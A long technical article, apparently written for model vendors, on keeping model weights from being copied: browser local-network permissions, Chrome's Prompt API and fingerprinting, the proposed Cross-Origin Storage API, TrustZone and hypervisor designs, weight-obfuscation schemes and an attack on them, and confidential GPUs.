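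Chrome should block most rebinding attacks on a server like Ollama without prompting the user. Only pages loaded over https may request the permission, but the attacker's page must use http to match the local server's scheme. Google let sites opt out of the https requirement in a trial due to end with Chrome 152.

The first version of the permission didn't cover WebSockets, and Google postponed adding them from Chrome 144 to 147. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, now lists them among the affected requests. When Google extended the trial, Android WebView, which many Android apps use to display web pages, still granted the permission automatically, so a page inside such an app could reach a local server without the user's agreement.

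It is less clear whether browsers restrict requests to the loopback address from a page on the local network, such as a router's settings page that an attacker has altered. Chromestatus and MDN include these requests in the restrictions, but a comment in browser test code on Searchfox, a site for reading source code, describes them as "not yet restricted".

#### Firefox and Safari

Firefox introduced its permission prompt gradually. According to Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*, the rollout began in version 149 for people who use strict tracking protection, and the wider release began in version 151. The protection was on by default for desktop users in version 153, according to CyberInsider. Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* reports that version 154 extended it to WebSockets. Luz didn't say which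 version of Firefox his team used against NemoClaw, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the prompt would have stopped the attack.

Safari is further from enforcing the restrictions. In July 2026, *Widen IPAddressSpace to distinguish loopback from other local addresses* (Gower, 2026) described a change to WebKit, Safari's engine, as preparation for enforcing them, and said that enforcement would need to treat loopback addresses more permissively than the rest of the local network. If Apple keeps to that plan, Safari may protect printers on the local network better than model servers on the user's own machine. For now, a vendor should assume that Safari shows no prompt.

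#### What happens when the user clicks Allow

Many legitimate websites need to contact local programs. In the specification's example, an employee's company login page has to reach an authentication app on the same computer. Box, a file storage company, uses a local program to open documents from its website on the user's desktop, and it added instructions for allowing access. *SharePoint / OneDrive Prompt to Access Local Network*, a help desk page from the Canadian university UFV, tells people to click Allow so that two Microsoft services work properly. The advice is reasonable for those sites, but it teaches people to agree to the same prompt elsewhere.

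The loopback permission is also broader than most users would expect. It covers loopback addresses in general, so a site that was given permission to reach its own helper program can also send requests to a model server on another port. If an attacker later takes over that site, the browser will not prompt the user again, and only the server's own checks will protect the weights.

Organisations can make this decision for their employees with a Chrome policy setting that lets an administrator grant the permission in advance to the few sites that need it and refuse it to all others. A vendor that sells a local model to businesses can recommend this setting, but on home computers it has to expect old browsers and users who click Allow. The server therefore needs to reject unknown hosts and origins even when the browser lets the request through.

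## Limiting what web pages get from models that run in the browser

A developer can add AI features to a website without a local server, with its open port and permission prompts, by running the model in the browser. The risk to the weights then depends on who supplies the model. Pages can get answers from a model that comes with the browser but not its weights file, while a page that supplies its own model sends a copy of the weights to every visitor's browser.

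### The Prompt API

Google enabled the Prompt API for websites in desktop Chrome 148 in May 2026, about a year after making it available to browser extensions. A page opens a session with Gemini Nano, sends it text, images or audio, and gets text back. The specification, Web Machine Learning's *Prompt API*, defines functions for opening, copying and closing sessions, sending prompts, and measuring how much of the model's input limit a prompt uses. None of these functions returns the weight file, its location on the disk, or the probabilities the model gave to other possible answers. A page therefore gets less information about the model than someone who holds the weights, but it can still collect answers to train a surrogate model.

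A page also can't extract a user's emails from the model by prompting it, as an attacker might with a model fine-tuned on private data. The Chrome team stated in its request for a design review, recorded in W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), that the model is never trained on the user's local data and has no access to it.

Websites can't replace the model or add their own adapter, so a site that uses the Prompt API has no weights to protect. It may have put a lot of effort into its prompts, but those are usually in the page's code, where any visitor can read them.

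### Which pages may use the browser's model

The Prompt API works only on pages loaded over https. According to MDN's *Prompt API*, a page can open a session only if the user has recently interacted with it, for example by clicking. By default, only the main page and frames (pages displayed inside it) from the same origin may use the model, according to MDN's *Permissions-Policy*.

Suppose a news site shows another company's advertisement in a frame. The browser tells the advertisement's code that the model is unavailable, and any attempt by that code to open a session fails. The news site can grant access by adding allow="language-model" to the frame. If the site also sends a Permissions-Policy header with a list of trusted origins, the frame needs the attribute and its origin must be on the list.

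These rules apply to frames, not individual scripts. If the news site loads the advertiser's JavaScript directly into its own page, that code runs with the news site's origin and has the same access to the model as the site's own code. A site that doesn't need the model can send the header with an empty list, which blocks the API for every script on the page.

### What a page can learn about the device

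Before opening a session, a page can check whether the model is available, downloadable, downloading or unavailable. This check doesn't require a click, and the answer can reveal something about the user's past activity and hardware. Site operators can use such details for fingerprinting, combining many small facts about a browser to recognise it again without cookies. *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (Doty and Ritter, 2025) advises designers of new web features on how to limit fingerprinting.

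All sites share Chrome's copy of the model, so if it is already there on someone's first visit to a site, another site or one of Chrome's own features must have caused the download. That reveals very little about the user, but smaller downloads can reveal more. A former editor of the specification, who writes as domenic, explains that a browser may download an extra adapter or language pack for a particular combination of options. For example, Chrome needs a pack for each language to translate between Japanese and Korean. A site that could see that both packs were already installed would have a good clue to which languages its visitor reads.

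Websites can learn more from the hardware requirements. Chrome for Developers' *The Prompt API* (2025) lists more than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, or 16 gigabytes of main memory and four processor cores. DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, shows in *How Chrome’s New AI Web APIs Are Enabling Hardware Fingerprinting* how a website can use such thresholds to sort its visitors. In the traffic DataDome observed, 4% could run Chrome's summarising function, 50% could not, and the rest gave no definite answer. Among those that gave a definite answer, about 7% could run it. This is a poor estimate of how many people have suitable computers, because traffic to a bot-detection company includes many bots.

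DataDome also examined Chrome's source code and found that audio input required more graphics memory than text, over 6 gigabytes compared with about 3. A site can place many devices in one of three classes by checking whether each type of input is available. It can learn more by opening a session and measuring how long the model takes to start responding and how fast it generates text. DataDome found these measurements fairly stable over time but published no figures, and it describes the method as highly experimental.

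A bot can easily report a false processor count, but imitating the speed of a computer it doesn't have would be much harder. Speed measurements are therefore useful to companies that want to keep bots out, but they can also help an advertiser recognise a real person.

The specification for Chrome's writing functions, which also covers the Prompt API, includes several defences that domenic (2025) added in April 2025:

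- Opening a session can use up the user's click, so a page can't start a series of downloads with a single click.
- The browser may show a permission prompt or the progress of the download, which makes secret probing harder.
- The browser may report a model as "downloadable" when it is already downloading, to hide what another site started.
- If a page cancels a download, the browser may continue it in the background. A half-finished download would otherwise be another clue for the next site.

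Hiding the status doesn't fully remove the clue, because a page can still measure how long a session takes to open. The defences also do little to hide information about the device's hardware, since a site has to know whether the device can run the model.

### The dispute over shipping it

Bogadi (2026) argues in *Intent to Ship*, the request to release the API, that a model supplied by the browser saves users bandwidth and disk space and is easier for developers to use. Reilly Grant, a Chrome developer, summed up the policy as "The browser picks the model" and added that users benefit from sharing one model, or a small set, because otherwise each site would have to download its own.

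Mozilla opposes the API for much the same reason. CyberInsider reports that Mozilla's Jake Archibald expects developers to adapt their prompts to one model's quirks, so their sites may work badly with other models. Mozilla also objects that Chrome's users must accept Google's policy on prohibited uses of AI, according to a summary on daily.dev. Mozilla wants developers to experiment first with a browser extension that lets them specify the model.

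Microsoft helped design the API but decided to leave it off in its Edge browser for the time being. Alex Russell of the Edge team warned that applications could break when a browser changes its model, because a page can't request a particular version. Grant replied that Chrome had already moved from one version of Gemini Nano to the next during the trial, though he acknowledged the trial had few users.

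These objections are about compatibility and Google's influence, not about the API exposing the weights. The Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for the web standards body W3C, raised a concern closer to unauthorised use, that a site could secretly use its visitors' computers to answer other people's prompts. The specification's editor replied that the security section already dealt with this, and that some quotations in the review did not appear in the document it cited. The group apologised the next day and reopened the review, which ended without consensus.

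The mistakes weaken that first review, but the concern about computing power is still reasonable. A page needs a user's click to open a session but not to send each prompt, so after one click it could keep the model running for as long as the tab stays open.

On 22 May, after Chrome 148 had shipped, the developers who approve new features in Chrome's engine asked the team to reduce the compatibility risk. Among other things, they requested a fully open-source version that performs about as well as Chrome's. If Google provides one with published weights, attackers will have even less reason to steal Gemini Nano.

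### When the page supplies the model

A site that needs a model the browser doesn't offer can send its own. *Experimenting with the proposed Cross-Origin Storage API in Transformers.js* (Steiner, 2026) demonstrates this with a page that turns speech into text, using a small version of the Whisper model and Transformers.js, Hugging Face's library for running models in web pages. On the first visit, the page's code downloads 177 megabytes of model and software files and saves them in the browser's storage. On reload, the code reads the saved files and the model is ready almost at once.

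Chrome's developer tools list the files by name, and a visitor can save them from there. The visitor also receives the code that runs the model, so they don't have to work out the model's format. This does no harm in Steiner's example because Whisper is public, but a company that sent a secret model this way would give it to every visitor.

Several measures can still limit what others do with the file:

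| Measure | Another website | The visitor |
|---|---|---|
| CORS rules that allow only the company's own pages | Its pages can't read the file from the company's server | Can save the file |
| A login and a link that expires after a few minutes | A copied link soon stops working | Can save the file before the link expires |
| Encryption, with the key sent to the page | Can't use the encrypted file without the key | Can capture the weights after the page decrypts them |

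CORS rules are worth setting even for a public model. Without them, if another site with 100,000 visitors loaded the 177-megabyte model from the company's server, the company would deliver 17.7 terabytes for someone else's product. But only browsers enforce these rules, so a download program can ignore them. Anyone with a saved copy can also put it on their own server, where the company's rules don't apply. Requiring a login at least gives the company a record of which accounts downloaded the model.

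### Why another site can't read the stored copy

The browser lets a page open saved files only from the storage area for that page's own origin. A malicious site therefore can't read another site's saved model, even if it knows the file's name and address.

Browsers also divide the ordinary cache, where they keep recent downloads, by site. Sites used to share this cache, so if two of them needed the same file from the same address, the browser downloaded it only once. Alfy (2026) explains in *I wanted the browser to just ship jQuery* how this revealed people's browsing. A site could load a file that only a competitor used and time the response. If the file arrived very quickly, it was already in the cache, so the visitor had been to the competitor's site. Safari was the first to separate the cache, followed by Chrome in October 2020 and Firefox in January 2021. The change increased the data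 Chrome downloaded by about 4%.

Separate storage protects a model only from other origins. An origin doesn't include the path in a page's address, so two projects in different folders of the same website share their storage. A script that an attacker inserts into the company's own page can also read the model. A company can reduce both risks by giving the model's page its own subdomain and loading as few outside scripts there as possible.

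**Browser extensions** can get around the separation between sites. Many have permission to read and change data on every site, so they can run code inside the company's page, read the stored model and send it elsewhere. They can also change the CORS headers on a server's reply so that another site's page can read the model file. Users often grant this permission for things like blocking ads, and the website cannot reliably prevent it.

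With the Prompt API, by contrast, an extension gets text from the browser's model, just as a page does. Extensions can also adjust the randomness of the model's output, but this doesn't give them the weights. When Chrome 148 came out, ordinary pages could make this adjustment only in a trial.

### A proposal to share files between sites

When each site's files are stored separately, a user who visits two sites that need the same 8-gigabyte model file has to download and store 16 gigabytes, as WICG's *Explainer for the Cross-Origin Storage (COS) API* points out. The proposed API would let the sites share one copy.

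The browser would identify each file by its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint of its contents. A page requests a file by its hash, and if the browser has the file and the page is allowed to read it, the page gets it without a download. Otherwise the page downloads the file and can store it for next time, specifying which origins may read it. The browser hashes whatever the page stores and rejects the file if the result doesn't match the hash the page gave, so a malicious site can't store an altered model under a well-known model's hash.

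Suppose a company runs an office suite at write.example.com and stores a private proofreading model in this shared storage. A rival learns the model's hash, which isn't difficult because the office suite's code has to include it to request the file. Steiner himself notes that "hashes are not a secret".

Nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. The hash is useful to the rival only if the browser will exchange it for the file, which depends on the setting the company chose. In W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of the proposal's review, Steiner describes three:

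| Setting | Who may read the file | What the rival's page gets with the hash |
|---|---|---|
| No origins specified (the default) | Pages from the same site | "Not found" |
| A list of origins | Those origins and other pages from the same sites | "Not found" |
| All origins | Any page, if the hash is on a public list of widely used files | The whole model if the hash is on the list, otherwise "not found" |

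In the worst case, the rival's page could read the model from the computer of anyone who had used the office suite, then upload it. The rival would not have to contact the company's server, so the server's logins and expiring links would not protect the model.

The Public Hash List should prevent this. A file's hash gets onto the list only if many independent sites use the file, which shouldn't happen with a private model unless it has already leaked. But the list is meant to hide people's browsing history, so a company shouldn't rely on it to keep a model secret.

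The rival could also try to change a restricted file's setting to "all origins". The proposal lets any site do this, but the site has to supply the complete file again, so knowing the hash is not enough. The company can't reverse the change, because the browser ignores later attempts to restrict a file that is available to all origins. One mistake can therefore expose the model for as long as that browser keeps the file.

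Even the default setting is less strict than ordinary storage, because WHATWG's HTML standard ignores subdomains and port numbers when it defines "same site". With ordinary storage, only pages on write.example.com could read a model stored there, but the new default would also let an old forum at forum.example.com read it. An attacker who took over the forum could then copy the model from the browser of anyone they persuaded to visit.

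Developers should also be careful with older examples, because in the earlier draft that WICG's explainer describes, a file was available to every site unless the developer restricted it. The experimental option in Transformers.js is meant to share files with other sites, so a developer with private weights should leave it off. Steiner calls the option "completely risk-free" because the page falls back to ordinary storage if the new API is missing, and that is fair for public models.

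### Safeguards, objections and current status

Most of the proposal's safeguards protect the user's browsing history. If only three sites use a file, finding it in a browser shows that the user has probably visited one of them. Besides the public list, the browser can limit how many files a site may look up, watch for hashes that seem unique to one user, and show a permission prompt. According to WICG's *Self-Review Questionnaire*, pages in private browsing mode can't access files stored earlier.

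The browser may also occasionally return "not found" for a file it has. Alfy notes that it must not do this for files of a gigabyte or more, because downloading them again would be too wasteful. Most language models are that large, so they don't get this safeguard.

A W3C reviewer pointed out that two cooperating sites could use shared files to track people. The sites agree on ten files. The first site stores some of them in a visitor's browser, and the second checks which ones are there. Ten files allow 1,024 combinations, and 33 files would allow enough to give everyone on Earth a different combination. But other sites may already have stored some of the files, and limits on lookups would make the method slower. The reviewer suggested a fixed list of shareable files as a possible solution.

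Other reviewers doubted that one mechanism could suit both small code libraries and huge AI models. They also objected to an early plan to offer the API only in browsers that allow third-party cookies, which already let companies track people between sites. The group wants browsers to remove those cookies, and the proposal's developers are now working on a version that doesn't depend on them. Steiner also suggested that a browser could treat the public list as empty and offer only the two restricted settings. This would prevent a rival from getting the private model through the "all origins" setting, but it would also prevent unrelated sites from sharing public models, and that sharing was the main reason for the proposal.

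Mozilla agrees that repeated downloads are a problem but dislikes this solution, according to the reviewers. A Mozilla engineer quoted in WICG's explainer had said earlier that the company knew of no way to share weights privately except through functions like Chrome's writing tools, where the browser runs the model. So Mozilla accepts one of the main arguments for browser-supplied models even though it opposes the Prompt API.

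The project moved to WICG, a W3C group for early proposals, in January 2026 (Weiss, 2026). In August, Google's developers said they intended to build a prototype for Chromium, and Steiner has made experimental versions of several browsers. For now, most people who want to try the API have to install an extension that adds it to every page. The API is not an official standard. No browser has shipped it, according to Emscripten's *Cross-Origin Storage (COS)*, which documents support for it in a tool for building web software. In late November, the W3C reviewers were drafting a critical response but agreed to speak to Steiner first. They had published no conclusion by 2 December.

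### Choosing where to run the model

For general tasks such as summarising, the browser's own model is the simplest choice, because the site has no weights to deliver or protect. But the site needs an alternative for visitors who can't use that model. Chrome's model needs suitable hardware and plenty of free disk space, and websites couldn't use it on phones when the API launched. Developers also have to retest their prompts when Google changes the model.

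A site that needs a particular model, or the same model in every browser, can send public weights with the page. It should treat everything it sends as published. If a company runs a public model in the page with its own secret adapter, visitors receive the adapter too.

Weights that must stay secret have to remain on a server, so the company has to pay for the computing, and its users give up offline use and some privacy. The company also has to limit how many requests each account can make, because customers could still train a surrogate on the answers. Tasks that don't need the secret weights can still run in the browser. A legal research site, for example, could summarise documents with the browser's model and send only the questions that need its own fine-tuned model to the server.

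## Running the model inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can stop a device owner from copying the decrypted weights, because even the operating system can't read its memory. File permissions and encryption don't prevent this copying when the weights are in ordinary memory. A TEE also protects the weights from a malicious program that has gained administrator rights, but it adds little protection against websites, which can't read memory anyway.

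### What a TEE adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) enforces its access restrictions in hardware, so someone who controls the operating system can't remove them. The usual TEE on phones is Arm's TrustZone. It divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small separate operating system and a few trusted programs. Software in the normal world can't read the secure world's memory, whatever rights it has. When the phone starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the secure world's software, so the owner can't simply install a version that exposes the weights.

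To protect a model with a trusted execution environment (TEE), the vendor encrypts the weights with a key that only the TEE can use. Many TEEs also support attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software is running. The vendor's server can check this signed statement before releasing the key.

### Why large models are hard to fit

Phone makers designed the secure world for small jobs such as managing keys. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that it typically has between 10 and 32 megabytes of memory. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, stored at 8 bits per weight, needs almost 8 gigabytes, about 250 times the larger figure.

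Reserving 8 gigabytes permanently would take half the memory of a 16-gigabyte phone. Borrowing it for each prompt is slow, because TrustZone can protect only a few regions of memory (often eight) and each has to be one unbroken block. On a phone that has been running for a while, the free memory is scattered, so the system has to move other programs' data to clear a block. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FlexServe* on a development board with 16 gigabytes of memory, half of it in use. Getting 8 gigabytes in one block took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for the same amount in scattered pieces.

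The secure world is also slow at the calculations themselves. Many phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that speeds up AI models, but manufacturers usually assign it to the normal world, so the secure world has only the main processor. On the same board, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights took about 30 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on the main processor and about 2 seconds on the NPU.

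### TZ-LLM: the whole model inside

*TZ-LLM* runs the complete model in TrustZone's secure world and borrows both memory and the NPU when it needs them. It works as follows:

1. The device stores the weights in encrypted form. The model's key is itself encrypted with a key that the hardware reserves for the secure world, and the secure operating system gives the model's key only to the program that runs the model.
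2. When a prompt arrives, the secure world asks the normal operating system for a block of memory next to the memory it already holds. It checks the block's address, because a hostile system could offer the wrong one.
3. The normal operating system copies part of the encrypted weights from storage into the block. It can read this data but can't decrypt it.
4. The secure world closes the block to the normal world and decrypts the weights there. It also uses checksums to detect any changes the normal system made to the data.
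5. For large multiplications, the secure world takes over the NPU. It cuts the normal world off from the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read the protected memory.
6. After the answer, the secure world erases the weights and returns the memory, starting with the model's last layers. If the device has memory to spare, it keeps the first layers for the next prompt.

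A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM can load and decrypt later layers while the NPU works on earlier ones. This is less efficient for a model that uses only some of its weights for each prompt, because TZ-LLM loads all of them.

The NPU's driver, the software that operates it, has about 60,000 lines of code, and sharing the NPU could have required putting the driver in the secure world. TZ-LLM leaves scheduling and power management to the normal world's driver. The secure world contains only the part that launches protected jobs, about 1,000 lines, so there are fewer possible flaws in the code next to the weights.

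#### What the design trusts and excludes

TZ-LLM relies on the TrustZone hardware, the firmware that switches between the two worlds, the secure operating system, the small NPU driver, the NPU, and the program that runs the model. It treats everything in the normal world and all other programs in the secure world as hostile.

The program that runs the model is based on llama.cpp, so it may share llama.cpp's memory-safety flaws. The checksums should prevent a device owner from exploiting a flaw with a malformed model file, but the owner can still send any prompt. If a prompt could trigger a flaw that lets an attacker run code, that code would run in the same protected area as the weights.

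The design doesn't cover side channels (indirect clues such as timing), attacks on the encryption itself, attacks that only stop the model from working, or physical attacks on memory. The last is a serious gap for a vendor worried about device owners, because owners have physical access and TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. Still, reading memory chips takes more equipment and skill than copying a file.

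#### What it costs

The researchers tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small development board with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, an NPU and 16 gigabytes of memory. They used four models at 8 bits per weight: TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (3 billion), Phi-3 (3.8 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The table gives ranges across these models and three sets of realistic prompts. The speeds in the last column are an exception and come from a test with 128-token prompts.

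| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|
| A basic secure-world version, with no NPU or overlapping work | 76–91% shorter | 1–23% faster |
| An unprotected model loaded from storage for each prompt | 5–28% longer | 1–5% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8–21% longer on two sets of prompts; an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on the third, which had shorter prompts | 1–5% slower |

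The comparison with a model already in memory is the most relevant to local model servers that keep their model loaded between requests, as Ollama does. Their users would notice the extra wait with short prompts. Keeping more layers in protected memory would shorten the wait but leave less memory for other apps. Those apps also ran up to 6.7% slower in the researchers' test while TZ-LLM was collecting its memory.

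### Hiding memory with a hypervisor

A hypervisor is software that runs beneath an operating system and controls which memory the system can see. It can hide memory in small pieces, so a model doesn't need one unbroken block. *ASTER* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) notes that Android already relies on hypervisors called pKVM and Gunyah to isolate some sensitive services.

ASGARD uses pKVM to run a model in a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own small operating system. pKVM hides the virtual machine's memory from Android and gives the virtual machine direct control of the NPU. It resets the NPU before Android regains control, so no weights remain there. The manufacturer's NPU driver works unchanged, which matters because these drivers are often closed-source and written for ordinary operating systems.

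Moon and colleagues tested ASGARD with six small networks for recognising images and processing text. The best version ran between 1.4% faster and 6.1% slower than an unprotected model. Each virtual machine had only 512 megabytes of memory, so the test doesn't show how the design would perform with a language model of several gigabytes.

FlexServe was built for such models. It runs the model's software in TrustZone's secure world but keeps the weights in scattered pieces of ordinary memory, which a small hypervisor hides from Android. If Android runs short of memory, it can reclaim some, and FlexServe erases the weights there before returning it. Wu and colleagues compared FlexServe with a system that needed an unbroken block of memory but could use the NPU and overlapped loading with calculation, as TZ-LLM does. On average, FlexServe produced the first token 2.44 times as fast. The advantage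 almost disappeared when the device had plenty of free memory, because an unbroken block was then easy to find.

TZ-LLM considers a hypervisor but rejects it. In the paper's measurements, the hypervisor slowed other apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst for as long as it was active, whereas collecting an unbroken block of memory slows them only briefly. Wu and colleagues measured a similar average slowdown of 2.5%, but FlexServe switches off the hypervisor's protection when nobody has used the model for a while. Any weights still in the protected memory have to be erased before that, as TZ-LLM points out, so the next prompt has to wait for them to load again.

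Wu and colleagues also object that a design like ASGARD wastes memory on a second operating system. This hardly matters for a language model, because ASGARD's developers cut the virtual machine's software to 17.4 megabytes.

Both designs assume that the hypervisor has no exploitable flaws, and neither covers physical attacks. FlexServe also protects the vendor better than the user, because an attacker who controls Android can't read the weights but can read the prompts and answers of an ordinary app that uses the model.

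### Disguising the weights for an ordinary GPU

Other designs leave the fast processor, a GPU or NPU, outside the TEE and send it disguised weights. The processor multiplies with these weights, and the TEE recovers the correct result from its output. The TEE also does the lighter steps between multiplications. Researchers call this TEE-shielded partition, or split execution.

Suppose one of the model's tables is W = [[1, 2], [3, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row. The TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps the columns. The GPU receives [[10, 2], [5, 6]].

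For the input [1, 1], the GPU adds up each column and returns [15, 8]. The TEE swaps these numbers back to [8, 15], then divides the first by 2 and the second by 5. The result is [4, 3], the same as the original table would have given.

The saving is much larger with a real table. If it has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, the GPU does about 4.2 million multiplications for each token, while the TEE does 2,048 divisions and puts the results in order.

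But the disguise doesn't hide the ratio between the numbers in each column. The column (2, 1) became (10, 5), and its first number is still twice its second. The column (1, 3) became (2, 6), and its second number is still three times its first. If each column is drawn as an arrow on a graph, the disguise changes the arrows' lengths and order but not their directions.

#### A general form for the published schemes

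Researchers have proposed many such disguises, usually with a separate security argument for each. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven of them are special cases of one formula:

(W + S + L)DΠ

- **W** is the original table of weights.
- **S** is a sparse mask, a table of the same size that is almost entirely zeros. Adding it changes only a few weights.
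- **L** is a low-rank mask. It can change every weight, but it is the product of two thin tables, like a LoRA adapter.
- **D** multiplies each column by its own number, none of them zero.
- **Π** changes the order of the columns.

In the example, S and L are zero, D contains 2 and 5, and Π swaps the two columns. If a scheme uses masks, the TEE also has to calculate how much they added to the result and subtract it. This takes little computation for S because it has few entries, and for L because its two tables are thin. A fully random mask would hide the weights much better, but calculating its effect would take the TEE as long as the original multiplication.

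| Published scheme | Parts of the formula it uses |
|---|---|
| NNSplitter, Magnitude | S |
| LoRO | L |
| Soter, TSQP | D |
| TransLinkGuard | Π |
| ArrowCloak | L, D and Π |

The formula describes how each scheme disguises its tables, which may be only part of the system. It doesn't cover some split designs, such as GroupCover, which mixes groups of columns together. However, Zhou and colleagues suspect that an attacker could often guess the groups.

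#### Why the disguise leaks

None of the four operations hides the directions of the columns well. Scaling and reordering don't change them. A sparse mask changes too few numbers to alter a column's direction much. A low-rank mask can change a column a lot, but only along a few directions, and the rest of the column stays visible. Combining the operations doesn't help enough, because each leaves much of the same information exposed.

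The attacker can also use a public model to estimate roughly where the secret model's columns should point. Many proprietary models are fine-tuned from published ones, and fine-tuning usually changes each column only slightly.

Some schemes change the disguise every few requests to limit what an attacker can learn from any one version. Zhou and colleagues found that this can weaken the protection, because the attacker gets several differently disguised copies of the same table and may learn something new from each.

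#### How well the attack worked

In the experiments, the attacker controlled the device and could record everything the TEE sent to the GPU, but couldn't break into the TEE. The attacker also had the public base model and a set of labelled examples no larger than 1% of the original training data, which they could collect by querying the protected model. An attack succeeded if the resulting surrogate's accuracy was no more than five percentage points below the original's.

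Zhou and colleagues tested four models: BERT-Base (110 million weights), the image model ViT-Base (86 million), and two versions of Qwen2.5 (490 million and 1.54 billion). ViT-Base classified images, and the others did three language tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive. The table shows averages over the ten combinations of model and task. In each case, the attacker had the same small set of examples for further training.

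| What the attacker started with | Average accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| The original weights, without any disguise | 91.1% |
| Weights disguised as in NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard or ArrowCloak | 90.3–90.6%, depending on the scheme |
| Weights disguised with all four operations | 90.0% |
| Only the public base model | 62.5% |

For each task, the surrogates made from disguised weights scored at most three points below the one made from the original weights. The disguises did protect against a thief who used the disguised weights directly, since that gave an average accuracy of only about 40%.

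This is strong evidence against relying on these disguises for models fine-tuned from a public base. It is weaker evidence about large models that write text, because the biggest model tested had 1.54 billion weights and every task was classification. Most of the results also come from a single run. If a vendor trained its model from scratch and published nothing similar, the attacker would have no public model to use, and the experiments don't show how well the attack would work without one.

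#### The proposed repair

Zhou and colleagues propose mixing the columns, so that every column the GPU receives combines two original columns. They mix the rows in a similar way and change the input to match, so the final result stays correct. The original directions are no longer visible in any single column.

The same attack on weights disguised this way produced surrogates that averaged 62.2% accuracy across nine combinations of model and task. Starting from only the public model gave almost the same average, so overall the disguised weights no longer helped the attacker. For the smaller Qwen model on the review task, however, the surrogate reached 67%, compared with 51% from the public model alone. Guessing would get about 50%, so the attacker may still have learned something, though the original model scored about 94%.

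The researchers didn't adapt their attack to the new disguise, and they don't claim it is secure in general. An attacker who knew about the mixing would look for ways to undo it. Several earlier schemes also withstood the attacks their designers tried, so for now a vendor should treat the repair as experimental.

Speed is another problem. In the researchers' prototype, one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds with the new disguise, and the GPU spent less than 5 milliseconds of that calculating. Moving data between the TEE and the GPU and recovering the results took most of the rest. ArrowCloak took about as long on the same prototype, which was written in Python and could probably be much faster. But Moon and colleagues found a similar problem on an NPU, where ASGARD ran an image network more than four times as fast as their reconstruction of ShadowNet, another split design.

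### Keeping only the sensitive parts inside

A vendor can also keep only the parts of the model it considers more important in the TEE. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) does this using an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card and Intel SGX, a TEE that protects part of a single program.

The paper is inconsistent about which computations run in the TEE and which run on the GPU. Its abstract describes sending encrypted multiplications to the GPU, as other split designs do. Its table of components instead puts most of the large multiplications in the TEE, along with any LoRA adapters, and leaves the GPU with lighter work such as adding results together. The abstract also places the non-linear steps in the TEE, while the table puts some of them on the GPU. Anyone who wants to build on the design would have to check the code to see which parts it protects.

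The test used a cut-down version of Llama 2 with four layers, where the smallest full version has 32.

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Only on the GPU | 17.4 |
| SecureInfer | 8.4 |
| Only in the TEE | 1.8 |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times as fast as the TEE alone and about half as fast as the GPU alone. A full-size model would be much slower than the small one tested. Even without protection, the small model ran slowly for such a powerful GPU, so the software could probably be made much faster.

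Nayan and colleagues assume an attacker with ordinary user rights who can't break into the TEE. This assumption fits a malicious program better than a device owner with administrator rights. They also tested an attacker who trained a surrogate on the model's outputs, and the surrogate matched only 56% of the tokens. SecureInfer had slightly altered those outputs, which probably explains much of the result, because a TEE doesn't stop an attacker from collecting outputs.

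When only the adapters are secret, a common approach is to keep all of them in the TEE and run the public model on the GPU. Because adapters are spread throughout the model, the TEE and GPU must constantly exchange data, which slows the model down. *AegisGuard* measures which adapters would help a thief most, keeps those in the TEE, and leaves the others on the GPU. This saves time but gives the device owner some of the secret weights, so its security depends on measuring the adapters' importance correctly.

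### Confidential GPUs

A confidential GPU extends the TEE to the graphics processor, so the vendor doesn't have to disguise the weights or leave some of them outside. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 can do this when paired with a suitable processor. With Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), for example, the model runs in a virtual machine whose memory the host's operating system can't read. Data travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for this connection only after attestation confirms that the hardware and software are genuine.

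Protected hardware can run a model at nearly full speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models with and without protection on a server with eight B200s. A well-configured system lost 1–3% of its speed, while systems with poorly suited software or settings lost 30–40%. Much of the difference came from how the software sent commands to the GPU. Each separate command took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In one test that sent about 181 commands for every token, protection made the system 2.4 times slower. Bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4%.

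Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed the hardware was secure. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found a performance loss of 4–8% on the older H100, which doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory. They also ran Llama 2 entirely on Intel server processors, where SGX and TDX generally reduced speed by less than 10%. Models spread across two processors slowed down more, by up to 24% with TDX. A company without confidential GPUs could therefore still protect a moderately sized model on its servers, though it would give up the GPU's speed.

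### Which consumer devices have the hardware

Confidential GPUs are data-centre products that customers can rent. Google Cloud, for example, offers H100s with TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

| Protected hardware | Consumer devices | Main obstacle for an app developer |
|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | Most phones with Arm processors | Usually needs the manufacturer's cooperation |
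| Protected virtual machines | Some Android phones | Standard versions don't give the virtual machine the NPU |
| Intel SGX | Older Intel computers | Newer consumer processors lack it; ordinary GPUs stay outside |
| Arm Confidential Compute Architecture | None in 2025 | No suitable phones |
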